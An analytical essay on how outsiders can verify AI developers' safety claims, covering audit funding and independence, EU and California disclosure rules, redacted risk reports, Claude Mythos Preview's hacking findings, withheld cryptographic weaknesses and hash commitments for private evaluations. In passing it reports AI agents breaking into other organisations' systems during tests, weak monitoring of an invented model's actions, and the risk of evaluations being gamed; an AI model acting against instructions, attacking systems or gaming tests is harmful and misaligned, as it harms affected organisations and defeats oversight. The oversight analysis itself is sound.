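Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. Few outside organisations could meet that standard at a large AI company. Brundage and colleagues suggest a lead auditor could hire specialists for each job, and accredited academics, including graduate students, could fill some of the gaps. They also want limited legal protection for auditors, because a small firm might otherwise refuse to examine the riskiest models for fear of a lawsuit.

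AI can do some of the reading. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR used roughly $400,000 of AI credits to analyse the records of the Hugging Face attack, which included about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million file fragments. The credits alone cost about as much as an entire AAL-1 audit is supposed to. This was an unusually large investigation, but AAL-3 would require auditors to monitor a whole company's models for years, so a few million dollars a year may be too low an estimate. METR also had to worry about whether the AI was summarising the evidence correctly, so people still have to check its work.

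Payment is a harder problem, because an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient even if the fee doesn't depend on the result. In other industries, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees can count as a threat to its independence. A firm whose only clients were five AI companies would get an average of 20 per cent of its fees from each. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI might need a higher limit, but that would relax the rule where auditors depend most on their clients. Their suggestion for AAL-3 is better, because it would require the money to come from someone other than the company under audit.

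Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund. No single company could then punish an auditor by withholding a fee. But companies could still favour lenient auditors if they kept the right to choose them, so the fund would need to choose the auditors as well as pay them.

The people who write the rules also have a stake in them. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), where Brundage works, takes donations from AI company employees, who may want stricter oversight of their employers but may also own shares that would lose value after an unfavourable audit. METR refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies. Several organisations whose staff helped write the AAL proposal, including METR, could also gain work from it.

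Deeper audits may create another conflict, because auditors who spend years inside a company get to know its staff. Lilian Edwards, a law professor whom Krywko interviewed, calls this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". The proposal's main protections are to use more than one auditor at AAL-3, and to have an oversight body read the unredacted reports and inspect the audit. These would help, but both require more experts, who are already scarce.

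### A high level is not a high mark

Companies will probably want to advertise their assurance levels, and customers may assume that AAL-3 indicates greater safety than AAL-1. Financial auditors have a similar problem, since much of the public believes an audit guarantees there was no fraud. Brundage and colleagues would require every report to state its scope, level and conclusions separately. But they also write about companies that "pass" audits and hold certifications, which encourages the same misunderstanding. A company should at least have to publish the auditor's conclusions wherever it mentions the level.

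In the biological example, the company chose the threshold of 100 harmful answers. If a sensible threshold were 50, the model's 60 would be too many, yet auditors at all four levels could correctly confirm that the model had stayed below the company's threshold. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to compare a company's practices with the law and industry best practice as well as with its own rules. But they admit that existing regulations contain few substantive safety standards to audit against.

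An audit also can't make a company act on the findings. According to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), Bogen, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, believes that outside testing alone won't make frontier models safe. If the auditors in the example had counted 110 harmful answers, they could have reported that the model was over the threshold, but a customer, an insurer or a regulator would have had to press the company to hold the model back.

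## Public and regulator versions of the same report: the EU and California

Anthropic could refuse to give a British parliamentary committee the full version of METR's assessment. Companies have less choice in the European Union and California, where the law specifies who gets what information about a model. EU law gives the regulator far more information than the public. California relies mainly on what companies publish and has stricter rules on how they explain what they leave out.

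The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models, which other firms can build into their own products, since 2 August 2025. *Transparency, copyright, security*, a guide by the law firm Kennedys, describes three audiences for disclosure under Article 53. Developers must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. They must also give necessary information to firms that build on the model and publish a summary of its training content. Article 55 adds duties for the most advanced models, which could pose "systemic risks" such as large cyberattacks or a loss of human control.

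Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice from July 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may ignore the Code if they can show in another way that they comply with the Act.

### The Model Documentation Form

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) provides a form that lists what developers should record about each model. Tick-boxes beside each item show whether it is meant for the AI Office, national authorities or firms building on the model.

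| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Firms building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, release date and general architecture | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Types and broad sources of training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the developer obtained and selected the data | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | No |
| Number of weights | Two significant figures | A range | A range |
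| Computing used for training | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | No |
| Evidence of the model's identity, such as a hash | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hardware and software needed to run the model | No | No | Yes |

Rounding is a simple kind of partial disclosure. If a developer used 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, the AI Office can learn that figure, a national authority can learn that it was around 10²⁵, and a customer learns nothing about it. The top range for the number of weights is "more than 1 trillion", so a customer couldn't distinguish a model with 1.2 trillion weights from one with 9 trillion.

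Withholding the hash from customers is harder to justify, because a firm that has tested a model for its own product needs to know whether the supplier has since changed it. A hash of the files would show this without revealing secrets. For a model that runs only on the developer's servers, the form accepts a web address instead of a hash, which wouldn't show a change to anyone.

The AI Office gets the items ticked in its column only on request. Officials must state their legal basis and purpose, and ask only for items they strictly need. Firms building on the model get their items without asking. They can also request anything else they need to understand the model's abilities and limits. Developers normally have 14 days to respond and may still protect trade secrets. They must keep each version of the documentation until ten years after the model's launch.

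National authorities probably won't request the items in their column often for now. They can do so mainly to check high-risk AI systems built on another company's model, and Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for certain high-risk systems until December 2027.

The form has no column for the public. Developers must publish contact details for requests, and the Code encourages them to consider publishing more. A company could complete every field and still score badly on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which counts only public information. The form has no field for test results, which go into a separate report.

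### The EU safety report and its public summary

Developers of the most advanced models who sign the Code's safety chapter must write a Safety and Security Model Report for each model. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI), the report must include

- all test results that help to explain the systemic risks, with the methods and scoring;
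- at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- a detailed argument that the risks are acceptable, with the safety margins and the conditions under which the argument would fail;
- any available reports from outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality agreements allow;
- a general description of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months.

The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the time the model goes on sale, and may redact only what national security laws require it to. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send the full report up to 15 business days late, but it must send its argument about acceptable risk without delay. It must generally update the report every six months for its most capable models, and sooner if something undermines the argument.

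The requirement to state in advance what would make the argument fail is a good one because it gives officials something definite to check later. The five samples are less useful. If graders had wrongly marked 40 harmful answers as harmless in a test of 500 questions, five random samples would miss all 40 about 66 per cent of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples and should do so for important tests.

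The public may get much less. Under the Code, companies have to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and they make that judgement first. They don't have to publish one for a model that counts as similarly safe as, or safer than, one they have already assessed. A summary must describe the results and safeguards in general terms. Companies may remove anything that would weaken the safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They don't have to mark or explain these removals, so readers can't tell whether a short report had its most important pages removed.

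Officials who have read the full report can't freely publish the parts missing from the public summary. Article 78 of the AI Act obliges them to respect trade secrets and other confidential information, and to protect the files against attackers. Without such a rule, companies would be reluctant to hand over candid reports. The confidential panel that Vishwarupe and colleagues proposed for NeurIPS would state publicly whether a summary is fair, but the Code doesn't provide for the AI Office to do so. Officials might therefore know that a summary was too optimistic while the public did not.

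### California's SB 53

California's Senate Bill 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The bill's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires these developers to publish two kinds of document.

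The first is a framework that explains how the company decides whether a model is dangerous, uses outside assessors, protects unreleased weights and manages risks from using its models internally. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

The second is a transparency report, due by the release of each new or substantially modified model. It must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. Companies may include this information in a system card, the longer document many already publish with a new model. Smaller developers of such models only have to publish basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses.

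A company may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as it can without revealing the redacted information, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

Corvid, the invented model, has monitoring software that reads only 3 per cent of its actions. Its owner could remove that figure and write, "We removed details of our monitoring because attackers could use them." This would probably satisfy the rule. Readers would learn that details of the monitoring were missing, but not that the missing figure undermined the company's claim that staff would notice an attack.

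SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The owner's claim about Corvid might break this rule, but nobody could tell without seeing the missing figure. SB 53 doesn't require companies to send the state their unredacted documents, although the Attorney General could presumably demand them in a lawsuit. An employee could also report the problem, and the official digest in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) describes protection for certain staff who tell the Attorney General about a suspected violation.

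The state does receive one confidential document, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from large developers' internal use of models. Developers must send this summary to the California Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. Only officials with a specific need may read the summaries, and the public can't obtain them under the state's public records law.

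New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is broadly similar to SB 53. But it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53 generally allows 15 days.

### One biological test in both systems

Suppose a company's new model gives 60 harmful answers to its 500 biology questions, and the company's threshold is 100. If the company has signed the Code and also comes under SB 53, its readers would receive the following:

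| Reader | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | The score, method, safety margin and at least five sample answers, unredacted | The public report, and a confidential summary only if the result is part of an assessment of internal use |
| Firms building on the model | No test result on the form, but they can ask for what they need to understand the model | The public report |
| Public | A general description of the result, if the company has to publish a summary | A summary of the assessment and its result, with any redactions explained |

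The company could probably satisfy both sets of publication rules with little more than a short description of the test and its safeguards and a sentence such as "The model remained below our threshold for biological risk". It wouldn't have to publish the 60, the 500 or the 100. The same sentence would still be true if the model had given 99 harmful answers. The AI Office could see that 99 was much closer to the threshold than 60, but Californian officials might not know.

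For this test, the EU therefore has a better-informed regulator, while California gives the public a firmer right to a summary. If a company publishes its Californian report online, Europeans can read it too, so the two laws partly make up for each other's gaps. The AI Office can compare that report with the full one and could ask the company about any differences.

### Redactions in published reports

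Anthropic's reports on its own models are a useful comparison, although SB 53 may not cover them directly, since a company can meet its duties through other documents. In its 2025 sabotage report, Anthropic marked all its redactions and gave reasons for them. This is close to what SB 53 now requires, and more than the EU's Code requires for a public summary. But readers needed METR to tell them which redactions were material, and neither SB 53 nor the Code requires companies to say which ones are.

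SB 53 also doesn't require anyone outside the company to check the company's description of a redaction against the redacted text. METR's small corrections to two of Anthropic's labels in the Claude Opus 4.6 report show that such descriptions can be wrong.

The easiest way around the redaction rule is to write less. SB 53 requires summaries of risk assessments, so a company doesn't have to explain why it left evidence out of the document, such as the full results of the staff survey behind Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report. A company that redacts ten lines of a detailed report has more to explain than one that writes a single vague paragraph. California could remove this incentive by requiring companies to list the important evidence that each report omits.

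### What regulators do with the information

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) lists them as the powers to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of the most advanced models. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, and appointed a scientific adviser to support its testing of models.

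OpenAI and Anthropic received requests about the summer's incidents, in which their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the AI Office had first found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. This is the best public evidence that officials examine what companies send them. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the Commission was still assessing the replies on 6 December. Formal investigations could open in December or January.

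The AI Act may not cover these incidents, because it exempts research and both companies were running tests at the time. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. A broad exemption would be a serious gap, since a model can do damage before its developer releases it. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. The Code gives signatories at most five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, but this deadline won't help if companies can treat their tests as exempt research.

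The unit responsible had only 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half people for eleven weeks. Ten studies of that size would take about a sixth of the unit's working year, so the unit could investigate a few questions in depth, but not every important claim from every company. AI Founders (2026), in *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků*, reports that eight think tanks asked the Commission to expand the team to 160 by 2030, and expects enforcement to depend mostly on complaints until the team grows.

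Because the companies' replies are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the AI Office has rerun any of their tests. The Code requires companies to supply evidence, and the Act lets the AI Office evaluate models itself, but neither guarantees that officials have checked a particular result.

California has weaker arrangements for checking what developers report. The Office of Emergency Services must review their incident reports, but SB 53 doesn't require it to verify their transparency reports or their summaries about internal use. An earlier draft in the CalMatters record would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030 and send the Attorney General a summary of the findings. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed. The independent auditor would have checked whether a company followed its own safety rules, though not necessarily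 whether its test results were right.

The Attorney General can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, that is 0.2 per cent of revenue, compared with a maximum of at least 3 per cent in the EU. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish annual reports on safety incidents, which will give the public some information about enforcement. The reports will contain only anonymised and combined information, so readers may not be able to tell which company's claims proved wrong.

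### Trade secrets and security

Companies object that wider disclosure would help competitors and attackers. This is a good argument against publishing the EU's Model Report in full, because besides test results, the report has to describe the security around the weights, any new technique that greatly improves a model's abilities or efficiency, and the company's plans for the next six months.

The argument is weaker against regulators, who don't compete with the companies and have a legal duty of confidentiality. The remaining concern is a leak, since the AI Office could hold sensitive plans from several rival companies and one successful attack might expose them all. The Code already allows companies to send reports through a secure channel that the AI Office chooses. For the most sensitive pages, officials could instead read the text on the company's own servers, much as some of the American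 Economic Association's checkers do with confidential data.

Outside evaluators are a harder case because they may work for several companies and have fewer resources to protect what they see. *Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a lobbying submission in the German parliament's register, opposed a draft of the Code that would have given them "non-restrictive" access to models. It argued that such access went far beyond existing practice, in which selected assessors work under strict security and confidentiality rules. It suggested outside research and bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws) instead. Both methods can uncover problems in a model that is already on sale, but they can't show whether a company graded its secret biology test correctly.

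A company can also claim trade secrecy to hide bad news. Corvid's owner could argue, perhaps correctly, that competitors would benefit from knowing how little of Corvid's activity the company monitors. SB 53 allows only necessary redactions, but the company itself decides what is necessary, and nobody else has to review that decision before publication.

Security reasons for a redaction often expire. Once Corvid's owner has extended its monitoring to all of the model's actions, the old figure of 3 per cent is much less useful to an attacker, but it would still help readers judge the company's earlier claim. Neither SB 53 nor the Code sets a date for reconsidering a redaction, though Navaie's proposed code of conduct for safety research would. Under SB 53, the company could delete the unredacted text after five years without ever showing it to anyone outside.

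## Findings withheld for security: Claude Mythos Preview and the cryptographic results of late 2026

Security researchers usually set a date for ending secrecy, unlike lawmakers in California and the EU. Under coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a researcher who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, allows a fixed time for repairs and then publishes the details. AI models strained this custom in 2026 by finding flaws far faster than people could repair them, and by finding weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption, which no single company can patch.

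Three disclosures from that year left outsiders with very different amounts to check:

| Disclosure | What was public | Who else saw more | What outsiders confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | A technical report, a redacted risk report and hashes of secret flaws | About 40 companies with access to the model, and the makers of the faulty software | The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the model's hacking ability, and security firms checked individual flaws |
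| Lattice cryptography, 30 November | Four papers with machine-checked proofs | Anthropic kept the model itself | A panel of cryptographers assessed the consequences |
| Weaknesses in cryptography now in use, 5 December | A statement of five paragraphs | The US government, which briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency | The British agency called the discovery new and valid |

### The restricted release of Mythos Preview

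Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not put it on general sale, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, it gave selected companies and open-source developers access so that they could fix important software before similar models became widely available. Fortune (2026) put the group at 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. In Fortune's article about a leak, the commentator Lindner said that thousands of people at these companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. *Anthropic Expands Mythos 5 for Security Audits* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that Anthropic opened a later version to corporate security teams in August, with safeguards and compulsory human review.

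*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is fairly open about the method. The team put a program and its source code in an isolated container, asked the model in one paragraph to find a security flaw, and started each copy of the model on a different file. The report fully explains several repaired flaws, including a 27-year-old bug that let an attacker crash computers running the OpenBSD operating system. Programmers can check these explanations against the source code. But more than 99 per cent of the flaws the model found were still unrepaired, so Carlini and colleagues withheld their details.

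A few spectacular examples can't show how often the model was wrong. *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay on the website of the security expert Bruce Schneier, compared the evidence to a "highlight reel". Anthropic had reported that its contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of 198 cases, but it had not reported how often the model flagged sound code.

Anthropic (2026) reported in a dashboard updated on 2 November that outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by Mythos Preview and other Claude models and confirmed 94.2 per cent as real. This rate includes bugs that had already been reported and bugs that the software's makers were unlikely to fix. The firms had reviewed only 17 per cent of the 37,966 candidate findings, and Anthropic prioritises the most severe, so the rate may not hold for the rest.

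The software's maintainers rated the flaws as less serious than Claude did. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared findings that both had rated. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3 per cent. Garrity's employer sells data on software flaws, but the ratings are public. Anthropic says the ratings differ because maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude doesn't have. Even so, the 89 per cent agreement in April came from contractors Anthropic had hired, and it made the claim of thousands of severe flaws seem better supported than it was.

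Anthropic also published a report on the risk that the model might act against its instructions. Vishwarupe and colleagues, who proposed the NeurIPS rules, use the release as an example and call it the most cooperative disclosure they could observe, yet key sections of the risk report were redacted and outsiders couldn't reproduce its safety claims. Three days after publication, Anthropic clarified in the changelog of its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) that staff had tried to defeat only one key component of its system for monitoring training. Readers of the public version could hardly have discovered this themselves.

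### What the UK AI Security Institute tested

AISI, a British government body, had access to the model and ran its own tests. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model must break into a small system to find a hidden piece of text, and simulated attacks that take many steps. The model did better than earlier ones on both. Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits* reports that in April the model could not reliably attack well-defended networks on its own. ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* reports that in May a newer version completed the attacks on both of AISI's simulated networks, one in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten.

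AISI's work is a replication because it used independently made tests. It supports Anthropic's general claim that the model was much better at hacking than its predecessors. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, which gathered about fifteen public benchmarks, also found a major advance in writing attacks. Neither could confirm the thousands of specific flaws that Anthropic kept secret.

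### Hashes of the secret flaws

Carlini and colleagues admitted that secrecy made some of their claims hard to verify, so they published hashes of 15 secret documents that readers could use to check the files later. The documents included two attacks on web browsers and a way past a phone's lock screen. They promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to the product's maker. By mid-July Anthropic had not replaced any of the 15, but it may still have been keeping the promise, since the deadline had not passed for flaws reported after 4 March.

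Anthropic has revealed other flaws through a larger ledger, which it opened in May and had filled with 7,349 hashes by 2 November. At first, an entry shows only the hash and a date. Once Anthropic has reported the flaw to the program's maker, the entry also shows the severity ratings and the date of discovery. When the period for repairs ends, Anthropic names the program and normally publishes the file behind the hash. The dashboard links to more than 90 public records of flaws at this stage. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to recompute a hash from the published file and compare it with the ledger.

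As of early December, no outsider appears to have published the results of such a comparison, although a programmer could do one in minutes. Garrity reviewed the ledger's totals, dates and severity ratings and found problems. In September the dashboard listed 421 repaired flaws and the ledger only 202. Garrity also doubts Anthropic's rate of confirmed findings because the ledger had more withdrawn and duplicate entries than repaired ones. This argument is weaker, since Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the description and computes a new hash.

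A matching hash would show that Anthropic had the description before it revealed the flaw, but not that the flaw was real or that a model found it without help. Carlini and colleagues point out that a committed file could even be empty. Anthropic also takes the dates from its own records, and they can be earlier than the day the hash was computed. By September it had added entries in only two large batches. An outsider can be sure only that a hash existed by the day it appeared online, and only if someone other than Anthropic kept a copy of the page.

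### Lattice proofs that anyone can check

Anthropic had already published some cryptographic attacks. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use, so the company had little reason to delay publication.

The blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that the two attacks need different checks. Anyone can run the HAWK code, which takes a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, and see whether it recovers the secret keys. The AES result is a subtle gain in speed, so somebody has to check the mathematics.

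The same is true of the results on lattice cryptography that Anthropic published on 30 November. Lattice cryptography relies on problems about grids of points in many dimensions, and its designers intend it to resist quantum computers. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (The Record, December 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the results. One of the four papers describes a new attack, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems.

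The proofs are in Lean, which FrontierMath Erdős also uses, so a computer can check them. The result of the check doesn't depend on who or what wrote the proof, just as anyone can confirm a factorisation by multiplying the factors, without knowing how someone found them. A sceptic can therefore check the proofs while Anthropic keeps the model secret.

People still have to read the theorem. If a company announced an attack that recovers any secret key in a day, but its theorem assumed the attacker already had half the key, Lean would accept the proof and the announcement would still be wrong.

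Even a correct theorem may not settle whether a system in use is safe. The main result is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows roughly like 2 to the power (log *n*)^*c*, where *n* is the size of the problem and *c* is a constant. In a hypothetical case where *n* is 1,024 and the logarithm is to base 2, the attack needs 2¹⁰⁰ steps if *c* is 2 and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ if *c* is 3. The second attack would be almost as slow as trying all 2¹⁰²⁴ possible values of a 1,024-bit key.

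In *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026), a panel of cryptographers called the Cryptography Incident Review Group found that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the US lattice standards for exchanging keys and signing messages. The panel expected the attack to improve but advised organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. NIST, the US standards agency, said on 3 December that it remained confident in its standards. The panel had presumably seen the papers early, since its assessment is also from November, but anyone who disagrees can work from the same proofs.

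Readers must still trust Anthropic about how the model reached the results, how much the company's staff helped and how many attempts failed. Readers need these details to judge the model's ability, but not to check whether the theorems are true.

### The weaknesses that nobody has named

On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, and they are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They consulted the US government on what to disclose and when. They say the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and pose no immediate threat to the public and no threat to NIST's post-quantum standards.

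The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) quotes two notices that US agencies issued on 2 December. In one, three agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), saw no immediate and widespread threat. In the other, the NSA alone described "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". A threat can be serious without being immediate, but readers could not tell whether the agencies meant that.

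The best outside confirmation comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the US had briefed. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reports that the centre called the discovery new and valid, said it concerned algorithms now in use, and saw no immediate threat. The public can conclude that a competent agency considers the discovery real. This is much better evidence than the companies' word alone, since the agency didn't make the discovery and has no product to promote.

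The public can't learn from the confirmation which algorithms are affected, how much easier an attack has become or what equipment it would need. It is also unclear whether the agency's experts worked through the mathematics or relied on the American briefing. The companies' statement doesn't make clear whether they found the same weakness, which would make the second discovery an independent replication, or two different ones, each with only one discoverer.

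### How long to wait

Someone who discovers a software flaw can set a deadline because a particular maker can repair the program. *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the deadlines for flaws that Anthropic reports on or after 1 January 2027. Garrity described the older terms in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*.

| Stage | Older policy | From 1 January 2027 |
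|---|---|---|
| Publication if a high-severity or critical flaw remains unrepaired | 90 days after the report | 30 days |
| Publication if any other flaw remains unrepaired | 90 days | 45 days |
| Usual wait between a repair and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |
| Extension if the maker is making progress | 14 days | 14 days |

If attackers are already using a flaw, the new target is seven days, which may be extended by another seven. The rules reward a quick repair. Full details of a critical flaw are due to be published on day 30 if the maker does nothing, but if it repairs the flaw on day 20, they normally stay private until day 50.

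Shorter deadlines make sense if others are likely to find the same flaws. Garrity found 18 cases in which somebody had repaired a flaw before Anthropic reported it. But of the 5,087 findings Anthropic had reported by 2 November, it knew of repairs for only 629. If the others are repaired as slowly, strict deadlines would expose many programs in use to attack. Anthropic can make exceptions for security reasons, and it had already failed to keep consistently to the older deadline. In June, Garrity counted ten findings that were still secret after more than 90 days.

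A weakness in an algorithm's mathematics takes longer to deal with, because everyone who uses the algorithm has to replace it. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their switch to post-quantum cryptography to take several years and now aim to finish in the first half of 2027. A 30-day deadline would therefore be reckless for a weakness that attackers could exploit. But the companies haven't set any deadline or a date for reconsidering the secrecy. Navaie's proposed code would require such a date when a release is delayed.

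### The case for and against delay

The strongest reason for delay is that AI has shortened the time attackers need. Carlini and colleagues describe how Mythos Preview turned publicly known, already repaired flaws in the Linux operating system into a working attack in less than a day, for under $2,000. Users who had not yet installed the repair would have been vulnerable. If a weakness in cryptography has not been repaired, attackers might be able to work out where to look from the name of the algorithm alone.

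Withholding the findings disadvantages the people it is meant to protect. A hospital that doesn't know which algorithms are weak can't decide which of its systems to replace first. It can follow the general advice to move to post-quantum standards, but it may spend months on systems that were never at risk. Anthropic and OpenAI know what they found and can replace their own exposed systems first.

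Governments that learn about a weakness early have an advantage too. The NSA protects American networks and spies on foreign ones, so it could in principle use a weakness while other countries are still exposed. There is no public evidence that it has done so, but people outside the US have reason to want their own experts to see the findings. Project Glasswing raised a milder version of this problem, since large technology companies could search their software with Mythos Preview months before smaller firms could.

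Withholding details also lets rumours spread. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets before officials and the companies coordinated their statements. The Rupture Brief reports that on 5 December bitcoin rose from about $43,300 to nearly $44,700 and lost the gain by mid-afternoon. Bitcoin's signatures use elliptic-curve mathematics, and the statement doesn't say whether that is affected. In *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, Johnson (2026) took the statement as a strong sign that no catastrophe was imminent. That is a fair reading, but it doesn't tell bitcoin owners whether they need to act.

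The companies and the British agency could have avoided some of this uncertainty without naming an algorithm. The companies could have published hashes of their findings, as Anthropic does for software flaws, and set a date for reconsidering the secrecy. The agency could have said whether its experts examined the mathematics or only heard a summary.

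## Technical proof that a private evaluation was run as stated

The hashes that Anthropic published for undisclosed software flaws let readers check whether a file has changed. Readers of a private evaluation also need evidence that the stated score came from running the stated model on the stated test, although they may never see the model, the questions or the answers. Researchers can supply this evidence in several ways, and by late 2026 the most demanding method worked on a model with 400 billion weights.

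### Secrets on both sides

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) describes the mutual privacy problem, in which a developer and an evaluator each need information that the other wants to keep private. The developer wants to hide its weights, training methods and safeguards, but the evaluator may need some of these to test the model well. The developer may also want to watch the queries to check that the evaluator stays within agreed limits, while the evaluator wants to hide its questions and scoring.

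Evaluators may need to hide their methods as well as their questions. Volkswagen sold cars with software that recognised an official emissions test from details such as the position of the steering wheel, and weakened the emission controls the rest of the time. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when one is taking place and runs the model itself.

As with ARC-AGI, most outside evaluators send their questions to the developer's server and have to trust the developer not to keep them. Many technical proposals have also protected only the developer. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes the basic workflow of PySyft, a program from the non-profit OpenMined. A researcher proposes test questions, the model's owner reads and approves them, and the researcher receives only the answers.

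Keeping a test secret from the developer can make the test worse. After an early audit by the group that became METR, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that a developer can give evaluators more access and information without seeing the test, and that independence is worth some duplicated work.

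A neutral intermediary could inspect both sides' secrets, but both sides would have to trust it. The following methods replace some of that trust with mathematics or hardware.

| Method | What it can show | What readers still have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | The files haven't changed since a certain date | That the files were true and complete on that date |
| Certified run | The stated code produced the output from the stated files | The organisation that signs the record |
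| Secure hardware | The same, while each side's files stay hidden from the other | The chip maker, the machine's host and the software |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A committed model produced the output | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof |

### Committing to the files

To commit to a file, its owner publishes the file's hash and keeps the file. For a private evaluation, this could work as follows:

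1. Before the test, the evaluator publishes a hash of the questions and grading rules, and the developer publishes a hash of the model file.
2. After the test, the developer publishes a single hash that covers the logs of all the answers.
3. An auditor picks some of the logs at random, and the developer reveals them.
4. The auditor checks that the logs match the published hash and tries to establish whether they are accurate.

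The single hash usually comes from a Merkle tree. The developer hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair and repeats until one hash remains. The developer can then prove that a record was among the 2,400 by revealing it with about 12 hashes, which disclose nothing useful about the other records. Each record should contain a long random number, because otherwise anyone could guess a short answer, hash the guess and see whether it matches.

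Suppose 24 of the 2,400 records are false and the auditor checks 300. The chance of missing all 24 is C(2376, 300) / C(2400, 300), or about 4 per cent, so the auditor has about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record. That chance falls to 33 per cent if only three records are false, and to 12.5 per cent if only one is. Sampling therefore suits checking a score, because a company would have to falsify many records to change it much. It is a poor way to check a claim that a model never did something, because the company could hide an exception by altering a single record.

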